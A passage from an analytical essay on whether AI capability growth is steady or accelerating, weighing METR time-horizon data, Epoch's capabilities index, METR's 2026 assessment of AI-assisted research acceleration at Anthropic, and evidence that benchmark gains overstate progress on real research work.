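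METR's data probably exaggerate the bend. GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes, and nine months later Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of 60 minutes, which means the horizon doubled about every 80 days. Over the next nine months, up to Opus 4.5, each doubling took about 113 days. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, offers a reason for the early burst. He recomputed the horizons without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder, so going from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models covered most of that easier range in 2024 and early 2025. But Epoch's index, which doesn't use human times, bends at about the same time, so the change of pace is unlikely to be only an artifact.

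Sources also disagree about whether growth has sped up again since October 2025, and the answer depends on the unreleased models in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi thinks those models show acceleration but grants that the public models alone could support an unchanged pace with one jump at Claude Mythos. Infobae reports that METR itself cautions that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site ixbt.com, OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is somewhat faster than Epoch's 14.

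### A jump that did not arrive

Progress in 2025 also supports the steady view. Companies greatly increased their use of reinforcement learning that year and finished several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. If large increases in effort caused jumps, there should have been one in 2025, but progress stayed steady.

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5 came out that month, and METR put its horizon at 138 minutes on the task set METR used at the time. Greenblatt concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than before, without any very large jumps. He estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 for 2024 and 210 historically.

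His figures put more of the speed-up in 2025 than METR's later figures do, so 2024 is only an approximate date for it. Models did pass the eight-hour mark six months later, with Opus 4.6, so for anyone planning around that mark, the steady view and the jump view differed by half a year.

### Long tasks turn small gains into sudden success

Anyone who argues that progress is steady has to explain why Willison and many others remember jumps. Part of the answer is that long tasks have many steps, and one bad step can ruin the result.

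Suppose a task has 50 steps that must all succeed, and each step fails independently with probability e. The chance of finishing the task is then (1 − e)⁵⁰. The table shows the chance of finishing tasks of three lengths as e repeatedly halves.

| Failure rate per step | 10-step task | 50-step task | 500-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 43% | 2% | 0% |
| 4% | 66% | 13% | 0% |
| 2% | 82% | 36% | 0% |
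| 1% | 90% | 61% | 1% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 78% | 8% |

Each row represents the same proportional improvement. Someone with 50-step tasks would see an agent go from useless to fairly dependable in four halvings, and would probably remember the middle of that period as a breakthrough. Someone with 10-step tasks would have found the agent useful much earlier and seen it improve gradually. Someone with 500-step tasks would still see little reason for excitement.

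The same formula explains why a steady fall in errors lengthens the time horizon so quickly. The number of steps at which success drops to 50% is roughly 0.69 divided by the failure rate. That gives 69 steps at 1% and 138 at 0.5%, so halving the failure rate doubles the horizon.

But METR's data show that this model is too simple. If steps are independent, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so 50% becomes 25%. On the curve for Opus 4.5 in METR's original results, 50% becomes about 40%, so improvement would feel less sudden than the chained model implies. In the chained model, halving the failure rate at each step can raise success on a task by as much as 25 percentage points, while one doubling of the horizon on METR's curve adds at most ten. Going from 13% to 61% would take two doublings in the chained model and almost six on METR's curve, or about 17 months even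 at the fast rate of one doubling every 89 days.

The gentler slope probably has two causes. Agents can notice and fix some of their mistakes, so a failed step doesn't always ruin the task. Tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty. A model could always complete half of all five-hour tasks and always fail the rest, and METR would record a 50% success rate. As the model improved, each task it had always failed would suddenly become one it always completed. METR's smooth curve would look the same whether success on each task jumped like this or rose gradually.

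### Tests with tasks of similar difficulty

Benchmarks can produce steep rises in much the same way. If every task on a test were equally hard, a model would fail nearly all of them until it became good enough, and then pass nearly all of them. Scores on a test with a wide range of difficulty would rise gradually, because each improvement in the model would bring only a few more tasks within reach.

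Scores on the corrected FrontierMath Tier 4 can be used to check this idea. On the logistic curve that Epoch AI uses, a steady rise in ability multiplies the odds of success on a test by the same factor every month. GPT-5 Pro, from October 2025, scored 19.5%, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scored about 75%. The odds therefore rose from about 0.24 to 3, or about 1.5-fold a month. If that rate continued, the score would reach about 87% in June and 96% in September. The records were 88% and 97.6%, so both predictions were within about one problem of the result.

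Those are only two predictions, but they show that a smooth rise in ability is enough to take a score from 19.5% to 97.6% in eleven months, if the test covers a fairly narrow range of difficulty.

ARC-AGI-3, the set of small games without instructions, fails the same check. Between March and the start of June 2026, the best score rose from 0.5% to 1.5%, so the odds of success about tripled. Over the next three months it reached 62.7%, and the odds rose about 110-fold. Steady growth in a single ability can't produce both figures. ARC Prize's explanation is that a model plays efficiently once it has worked out a game. That may account for the steepness, but it would still mean that models quickly gained the skill of working out games. People who think growth is steady have to treat ARC-AGI-3 as an exception, or as one uneven part of smooth overall progress.

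### Releases turn a slope into stairs

Even if a company improved its models a little every day, the public would see the improvement only on release days. At 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a flagship released every four months would score almost five points higher than the last, or roughly one doubling of the time horizon. A customer who skipped one release would see two doublings at once.

A customer who stays with one company also sees bigger steps than someone who follows the best model from any company. Willison was using Claude Sonnet 4.5 before Opus 4.5 came out eight weeks later. On METR's original tasks, Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 122 minutes and Opus 4.5 had one of 289, almost 2.4 times as long, which might well feel like a turning point. But when METR reran both models on the same tasks with new testing software, it got 164 and 270 minutes, a ratio of only 1.6. So the size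 of even the step from one Anthropic model to the next is uncertain, and Willison had some reason to find the two hard to tell apart on release day.

Testing organisations add further gaps. METR may not measure a new model for some time after its release, and may skip some releases entirely, according to its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. When it skips one, the next point on the chart looks like a bigger jump.

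Release dates can explain why Willison noticed his third turning point on a particular day, but not why game design became possible in September instead of March.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had a version of this argument several years earlier, about the effects of making models bigger. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues (2022) collected tasks on which small models scored near chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. They called an ability "emergent" if it was absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

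Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the scoring. For example, if a model adds two large numbers whose sum has five digits and gets each digit right 60% of the time, it gets the whole sum right about 8% of the time. At 90% per digit, that rises to 59%. A test that gives credit only for perfect answers shows a leap, while counting correct digits shows a gradual rise. When Schaeffer and his colleagues rescored the same model outputs with measures that gave partial credit, many of the sharp jumps became smooth.

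Later work didn't fully support either side. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that several supposedly emergent abilities followed a smooth S-shaped curve that was predictable from weaker models. But *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du and colleagues, 2024) found that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until a model became good enough at predicting text, and then improved. The pattern held under partial-credit scoring, so all-or-nothing scoring can't be the whole explanation.

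An all-or-nothing score is often the right one for people who use these models. An accountant can't use a total with four correct digits out of five. Although a partial-credit score is better for predicting when models will get the total right, the accountant needs the all-or-nothing score to judge whether to rely on it today.

### What a smooth average hides

A smooth average doesn't require any single skill to improve smoothly, which is the harder problem for the steady view. If a thousand skills each went from absent to perfect overnight, on dates scattered at random across four years, about 21 would arrive each month. An index averaging all thousand would climb by around two percentage points a month with little variation, and it would be accurate to report a steady trend. Yet every improvement in the index would be a jump, and someone who needed only one of the skills could wait years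 and then get it in a day.

Real skills are less extreme than this, but some clearly improved faster than the average in 2026, including the security skills of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 and the ability to play ARC-AGI-3's games, while Epoch's index stayed close to its straight trend line. That line is good evidence against a jump in everything at once, which few people claim, but very weak evidence against jumps in particular skills, because an average over many benchmarks would look smooth with or without them.

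Skills also differ widely within a single kind of job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. But its breakdown by type of work gives 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. An engineer who mostly writes that code would find the agents far less useful than the average suggests. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* points out that OpenAI's researchers may also have changed which tasks they handed over as the agents improved. Some of the rise could therefore reflect a different mix of work.

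The trend also gives little guidance on which skill will improve next. When OpenAI published its perplexity graph, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale. A forecaster who extended Epoch's line in early 2026 would have roughly predicted the September index, but could not have used the line to predict that models would get much better at unfamiliar games that summer while still struggling with much of OpenAI's own engineering work.

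## The case that growth is speeding up because AI helps build AI

People did nearly all of the research behind the straight trend lines of 2024 and 2025. Since then, AI companies have handed more and more of their research to their own models. If better models speed up research, and that research produces better models sooner, the trend line should get steeper. At the extreme, AI systems would design and build their successors without human help, which researchers call *recursive self-improvement*. Anthropic says it has not reached that point, but people who think growth is speeding up believe AI already helps enough to change the pace of progress.

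Anthropic uses an R&D Automation Index to track how much AI helps build AI. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that in August 2026 Claude had reached AL4, or "leads", for 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from below 1% in February. At that level, the model completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person oversees it. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but it did not have full autonomy in any area that Anthropic measured.

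In its essay *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic also reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because the figure counts lines of code and doesn't measure their quality. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, explored what the figure would imply if each line were as good and as concise as before 2025. In every economic model he tried, researchers' output more than doubled. He notes that others at METR disagree with him.

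Even if Kwa is right, Anthropic's models may not be improving twice as fast. A researcher who writes code in an hour instead of a day gains little if the experiment then waits a week for computing power. Finding out whether progress has sped up requires comparing how fast the models improved before and after AI took on this work.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff made that comparison at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, and published their assessment on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. The METR staff held around fifteen interviews and saw internal data on benchmark scores, headcount, AI use and *training compute*, the computing power used to train a model. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of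 its models for the work.

METR estimated that Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks in October 2026 was about double its pace from March 2024 to October 2025, with 1.3 or 3 times also plausible. METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called this guess substantially uncertain. METR's team disagreed on some points, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

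### How the slope comparison works

The estimate rests mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal benchmarks with the public ones, so nobody can compare an AECI score directly with one of Epoch's.

To look for acceleration, Anthropic plots its scores against time, fits one straight line before a chosen date and another after it, and divides the second slope by the first to get the speed-up. With the break at October 2025, METR estimates a speed-up of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). For example, if the first line rose 15 points a year, the second would rise 28.5 points a year, with an interval of 22.5 to 42.

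The interval accounts for noise in the scores but not for all of the analyst's choices. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when it varied those choices. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. The headline figure of about two is therefore METR's judgment, based on these estimates and evidence it could not publish.

If AI help doubled Anthropic's pace once and then stopped growing, the company's progress would follow a steeper but still straight line. Progress keeps accelerating only if each generation of models helps more than the last. METR thinks AI's contribution has grown over time, but a single change of slope isn't enough to tell whether that will continue.

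### A step or a steeper slope

A year of data may not even be enough to show that the trend has steepened. April's Claude Mythos Preview was far better than its predecessors, and one unusually good model can make the trend look faster.

Anthropic fitted a line through the scores of its best models up to February's Claude Opus 4.6 and found a rise of about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview landed 5.8 points above the line, which puts it about five months ahead of the trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, from Forecasting AI Futures, estimates that the leap from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview packed more than eight months of progress into two months. But Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released after Mythos Preview, did not show the same jump. It landed only one point above the line, within the margin of error.

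The table shows why the two explanations are hard to separate. It lists points gained since October 2025, given a normal pace of 15 points a year. In one case, Anthropic gains an extra 15 points at once in April 2026 but otherwise keeps its normal pace. In the other, its pace doubles to 30 points a year in October 2025 and stays at that level.

| Date | Normal pace | One 15-point step | Doubled pace |
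|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026, just before the step | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 |
| April 2026, just after the step | 7.5 | 22.5 | 15 |
| October 2026 | 15 | 30 | 30 |
| April 2027 | 22.5 | 37.5 | 45 |
| October 2027 | 30 | 45 | 60 |

The one-time step and the doubled pace give the same score in October 2026, when METR finished its work. A year later, they differ by 15 points. That is a year of progress at the normal pace, or about three doublings of the time horizon by Epoch's rule of thumb.

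The scores along the way could in principle distinguish a step from a steeper trend, but a company has only a few record-setting models in a year, and each score has its own error. If an analyst fits two lines that must meet at the break, a step will show up as a steeper second line. When Epoch AI tested for acceleration in earlier data, one of the trends it tried avoided this problem by allowing both a sudden shift in level and a change of slope.

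The step at Mythos Preview was probably too small to explain METR's result alone. A 1.9-fold speed-up from a baseline of 13.6 points a year would add about 12 points over a year, and Mythos Preview accounted for about six. The rest would have to come from later models. This check is rough because scores can shift whenever Anthropic refits its index.

The most important later models are not available to the public. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR saw three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished in July, August to September, and September to October. Because of them, thezvi rejects the idea that progress made a single jump at Mythos. They are strong evidence that the trend has become steeper, but that evidence has two weaknesses. The three models came from the same few months of research, so they are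 not three independent tests. The comparison also works only if METR dated old and new models in the same way. If it plotted the old ones by release date and the new ones by the end of training, the new ones will look further ahead than they are.

Another clue comes from Anthropic's *system cards*, the reports companies publish with each new model to describe its tests and risks. According to thezvi, the speed-up was estimated at 1.5 or more in the late-September card for Claude Opus 5.5, and at about 1.7 in the card for the smaller Haiku 5.5. METR's figure of 1.9 came next. If the speed-up were a one-off step, the estimates should fall as months of ordinary progress accumulate. In the table's step case, the average pace is twice normal by October 2026 but only 1.5 times normal a year later.

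Rising estimates therefore fit a steeper slope better than a step. But the three estimates are close together compared with METR's margin of error, and the first is only a minimum. According to Infobae, METR says its figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it had data on newer, unreleased models. More recent estimates would better distinguish a step from a doubled pace, since the gap between the two predictions grows by more than a point every month.

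### Why METR credits AI

An experiment in which Anthropic develops one model with AI help and another without it would settle what caused the speed-up. METR could not run that experiment, so it looked for other inputs that could have been the cause and asked the people doing the research.

Growth in training compute was the obvious explanation for the acceleration, but steady growth can explain only a steady trend. If tripling its compute every year raises a company's score by 15 points a year, then to gain 30 points in one year from compute alone, the company would have to triple its compute twice, a ninefold increase. Anthropic's compute has kept growing, but METR saw the figures for each kind of training and was confident that faster growth in compute had not caused the acceleration.

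That finding makes the acceleration harder to explain without AI. In the opening of the assessment, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, METR writes that a marked speed-up at Anthropic would be surprising. Research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute, so a speed-up would probably require remarkable growth in some other input. One such input, the amount of work done by AI, did grow remarkably in 2026.

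METR's 80% is AI's share of the increase in Anthropic's pace, not of all its progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace would have been 1.2 without AI. AI would then have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Bot Mutiny reports that METR applied this share only to the acceleration of October 2026, and thought that causes other than AI had probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025.

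The interviews suggest that AI mostly works as an assistant. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers described "signs of life". On this account, the doubling came before AI could do that work alone, so people who expected acceleration to begin only with full automation expected it too late.

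### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's staff reported much larger effects than METR did. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The Indian Express reports that this was double the estimate staff gave for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Infobae gives two reasons: people answered with little effort, and a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

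The second reason can explain most of the gap. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, half of it work that AI can do 12 times as fast and half of it waiting for experiments to finish. With AI, the project would take about 54 days, which is 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did its half instantly, the project would still take 50 days. The project's speed therefore depends much more on the part AI can't shorten than on whether AI speeds up the rest by 12 times, as staff say, or only 4.

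Outsiders had already criticised Anthropic's earlier surveys. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what question people were given and how long they spent answering it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February and objected to the small sample and framing of a staff survey. It also cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

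### Rival explanations

Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, accepts that Anthropic has sped up, but thinks much of the gain came from catching up with competitors. A company that starts behind can copy ideas that others have shown to work. If Anthropic had been 10 points behind the frontier in October 2025 and caught up in a year, while the frontier gained its usual 15 points, Anthropic would have gained 25. Its pace would have been almost 1.7 times the frontier's, even though the frontier had not sped up.

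METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers fits this explanation. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two readings. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would make its later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. In that case 1.4 is probably too low, because the competitors' older scores made the earlier frontier look better than it was.

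OpenAI's results also suggest that part of the speed-up is specific to Anthropic. OpenAI uses AI agents in its research too, but its internal version of the index has risen only about 1.2 times as fast as Epoch's public frontier. If AI help were enough to double a company's pace, OpenAI should have sped up more. The comparison is rough, because the two companies' indices use different tests and Anthropic's models may be more useful to its researchers.

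Another possible explanation is that Anthropic had much more to spend. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. They leave open how much of the gain came from AI. METR's finding on training compute doesn't rule out this explanation, since a company can also spend on staff, data and computing power for experiments.

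In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd calculates that revenue at frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In the part of 2026 before he wrote, it grew at an annual rate of eightfold. Anthropic's share of the total was rising because its revenue had been growing about tenfold a year.

Revenue also creates a feedback loop, because better models bring in more money, which pays for the research that makes models better still. This loop slows down when customers stop spending more or chips run short, however good the models are at research. It matters a great deal which of the two loops contributes more to growth, but the public evidence isn't enough to tell.

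A new training method could also have had this effect. Reasoning models are the usual explanation for the 2024 speed-up, which was 90% on Epoch AI's index, almost exactly as much as METR found at Anthropic. A near-doubling of the pace is therefore not on its own a sign that AI has begun to improve itself.

### What the index leaves out

METR lists other reasons why it may have overestimated the acceleration. One is that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the company's normal pace was 20 points a year instead of 15, a current pace of 28.5 would be 1.4 times as fast, not 1.9 times.

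The index also relies on tasks with easily checked results, and AI may improve faster on these than on other tasks because they suit reinforcement learning. METR says it is unsure how far the acceleration extends to broader and less well-defined work, and Naam cites OpenAI's success rates on its internal research tasks as evidence of much slower gains there. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, so scores are least certain for the newest models, and the case for acceleration depends on those models.

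METR may also have underestimated the acceleration. According to uncutnews.ch, METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, and evidence that AECI had sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects. Automating more research tasks could speed up progress again.

### Bottlenecks and redactions

How much further the acceleration can go depends on what holds research back. thezvi quotes METR as saying it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But METR was not confident in this assessment, and its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail.

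Readers can't check it either. METR submitted about 100 pages, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. The remaining evidence supports a change in benchmark growth better than it supports the 80% attribution or the absence of bottlenecks. For those two claims, the public has little besides METR's word.

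Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and could show others how to go faster. Naam called the redactions irresponsible for a company that says AI will soon double its pace of progress. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the research, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

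Publishing the redacted evidence might not have ended the argument. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them.

There are still some reasons to trust METR's judgment. It criticised the redactions even though, as Bot Mutiny reports, it recognised that it could lose access to companies in future by doing so. It disclosed that one member of its team had received a job offer from Anthropic and turned it down, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. It also contradicted Anthropic's published account, saying that the company's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

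The disagreement has practical consequences, because Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds for how much AI speeds up the company's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing about her colleagues' assessment, went further and said Anthropic appeared to have crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

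### What people had expected

METR's figure was higher than several well-informed people had predicted. According to thezvi, METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, predicted that growth in time horizons would probably slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending. thezvi was not surprised by METR's figure, and pointed out that staff at AI companies had been saying much the same for some time.

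METR's surprise makes the result more credible in one way, since METR was not looking to confirm what it already believed. It is also a reason for caution, because METR's earlier reasoning about diminishing returns and limited compute has not been shown to be wrong in general. Greenblatt's upper figure of 1.3 is the low value that METR said would not surprise it, and the estimate for all developers is only slightly higher, at 1.4. Someone who shared Greenblatt's expectation now has good reason to raise it, but the public evidence alone doesn't require them to raise it to two.

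## The case that benchmark gains overstate progress in real work

Everyone in the argument about acceleration relies on benchmark scores, but Naam thinks they are a poor guide to what AI can do at work. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (21 November 2026), he compared the length of task that models should manage according to their benchmark scores with the length that agents manage on real work inside AI companies. He estimated that agents had an 80% success rate on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The benchmark scores implied task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

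He disputes some well-known forecasts, including *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. In that scenario, AI can by about now complete software tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027 it can complete tasks that take more than a year. Naam calculates that the scenario overestimated task lengths in real work more than a hundredfold. He says the forecasters had to build their models before any company had published data on real work, which some companies have now done.

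### What OpenAI measured

Most of those data come from OpenAI, which first published success rates for coding agents on its researchers' everyday requests in September and updated them on 18 November. OpenAI said in September that it used an AI agent to judge whether each request had succeeded, and grouped requests by how long a person would probably have needed. It left out requests with an uncertain outcome. That may inflate the success rates because, as Lee points out, people at work may not agree on whether a finished task was done well.

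The November update estimates how often agents finished a task without human help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Both sides can cite this table. A model with an 80% horizon of nine hours should complete more than 80% of two-to-four-hour tasks. OpenAI's agents completed 46%, but their success rate on those tasks doubled in seven months and rose more than two and a half times on the longer tasks.

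Finishing without help is also a strict standard. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, so counting only unaided successes would have missed most of them. A researcher who spends five minutes correcting an agent may still save most of a day.

Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. The next table covers 1 August to 18 October, the period given in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The table mixes broad categories, such as communication, with narrower tasks, such as launching a training run.

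| Kind of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models | 25% |

The rates for monitoring, launching and running models come from OpenAI. Those for technical questions and environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, and the other three from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

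Part of the rise since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers give to agents. According to OpenAI's September report, researchers' use of agents between January and August grew notably for technical help and for monitoring runs, the two kinds of work at the top of the table.

A change like that can raise the success rate even if the agents never improve. Suppose they always complete 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of tasks that involve code for running models. If researchers at first handed over only the coding tasks, and later 40% monitoring and 60% coding, the overall rate would rise from 25% to 47%, about the rise OpenAI reported. The real mix surely didn't change that much. OpenAI also found that researchers were handing over longer and more high-level tasks, which would pull the rate down, and outsiders can't tell which effect was stronger.

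OpenAI's researchers value the agents. In a survey, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep them for three months. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. The researchers didn't have to act on these hypothetical answers, which have the same weakness as the polls at Anthropic. Their behavior is better evidence. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours to help colleagues fix their experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them.

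### How Naam gets to 16 minutes

Naam's comparison uses an 80% horizon, which is a fairer test of unsupervised work than the better-known 50% horizon. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls 50% "a low bar" and notes that nobody has data at 95% or 99%.

OpenAI's agents succeed on well under 80% of tasks that take two hours or more, so their 80% horizon must be much shorter than two hours. We can estimate it roughly by fitting METR's curve to the October success rates, with the two bands placed at their logarithmic midpoints, 2.8 and 5.7 hours. This gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The slope is 0.46, close to the 0.41 for Claude Opus 4.5 on METR's tasks.

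The exact match with Naam's figure is partly luck. The curve is fitted to only two points, and 16 minutes is far shorter than any task in either band. The same calculation would give 24 minutes if the 35% were 33%, and 10 minutes if it were 37%.

Naam also adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards before using it, which this calculation doesn't do. Researchers sometimes ask for something ambiguous or impossible, and the tools an agent depends on sometimes break. Benchmark developers try to remove such tasks, as Epoch AI did when it dropped seven FrontierMath problems. Leaving them in would make real work look harder for AI than it is.

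The size of the adjustment depends on how many of the tasks were impossible. If 10% were, an agent that finished 46% of all the tasks would have finished 51% of the possible ones, and on the rough curve above, the 80% horizon would rise from 16 minutes to 26. If 20% were impossible, it would rise to 44 minutes. Naam says the uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions much. That seems right for the size of the gap, because the benchmark figure would still be 12 times as long as 44 minutes.

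The Google figure is weaker evidence. Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon, but the chart covers only one period, so it can't show change. Naam describes only the OpenAI figure as adjusted, so part of the difference between 9 and 16 minutes may come from the adjustment. The two figures don't show that Google's agents are worse than OpenAI's.

### How Naam gets to nine hours

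Multiplying Naam's real horizons by his ratios gives the benchmark horizons he compared them with, about 8.8 hours for OpenAI and a little over 6 hours for Google. Both exceed the 80% horizon of about 4 hours he reads off METR's chart for Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026. He estimated later models' horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling and applying it to the 80% horizon.

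Going from 4 hours to 8.8 takes a little over one doubling, or nearly six points at five points per doubling. An error in that rule doesn't matter much over such a small rise. If a doubling took four points, the same rise would give a horizon of about 10.7 hours, and if it took seven, about 7 hours. Naam's ratio for OpenAI would then be 40 or 26 instead of 33. The rule is much riskier over larger rises. A 20-point rise means a 16-fold longer horizon at five points per doubling, but a 32-fold longer one at four and a tenfold longer one at six.

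Epoch's software index might suit this purpose better than its overall index. GPT-6 Astra scored two points lower on the software index, which would shorten the model's predicted horizon by about a quarter if the two scales are comparable.

METR's measurements of how long people take are a bigger source of error. If its horizons were too long by a factor of 2.3 (the margin in ErnestScribbler's check), Naam's ratio for OpenAI would fall from 33 to about 14. Several errors like this, all in the same direction, would be needed to remove the gap.

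### Whose time counts

Much of the gap may come from timing different people. METR times skilled people who know the field but have never seen the task or the code around it, while a researcher at OpenAI may have written the code they work on. Suppose a bug takes a newcomer 160 minutes, mostly spent finding the right file, and the program's original developer 16 minutes. An agent that can only just fix this bug has a horizon of 160 minutes if we time the newcomer and 16 minutes if we time the original developer, though its ability is the same.

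Naam acknowledges that METR understood an expert might be much faster than the people it timed, and that estimates put the difference at up to ten times. *AI 2027* also allowed for a gap. Removing the full tenfold difference would leave ratios of only about 3 and 4.

The full tenfold may not apply, though. OpenAI estimated how long a person would need for these tasks rather than timing its researchers. If those estimates are closer to a newcomer's time than an expert's, the two measures are already closer together, and more of the gap would need another explanation.

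The expert's time is also the right comparison for someone deciding whether to give an agent a job on their own code. They care how long the job would take them, and an agent that matches a newcomer may save them very little time. METR's version is better for a company deciding whether to hire another contractor. Correcting for expertise therefore makes the two horizons comparable, but it doesn't make the agents more useful to the experts.

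Naam attributes the rest of the gap to benchmarks favouring tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, which leaves out much of the mess of real work. METR partly agrees. Discussing ways to measure research speed-ups, METR (2026) wrote that the problems in AI research benchmarks often don't reflect work at the frontier. It suggested that agents might do well on textbook problems and still be unable to improve a highly optimised algorithm.

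A very small independent test also suggests that benchmark gains overstate progress. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a test in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main research questions from two unpublished AI papers. The original authors reviewed the two papers the agents produced and rejected both. These reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, so the test doesn't measure how large the gap is between benchmark results and real work. It does show agents failing at real research that no benchmark had prepared them for.

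### More code than finished software

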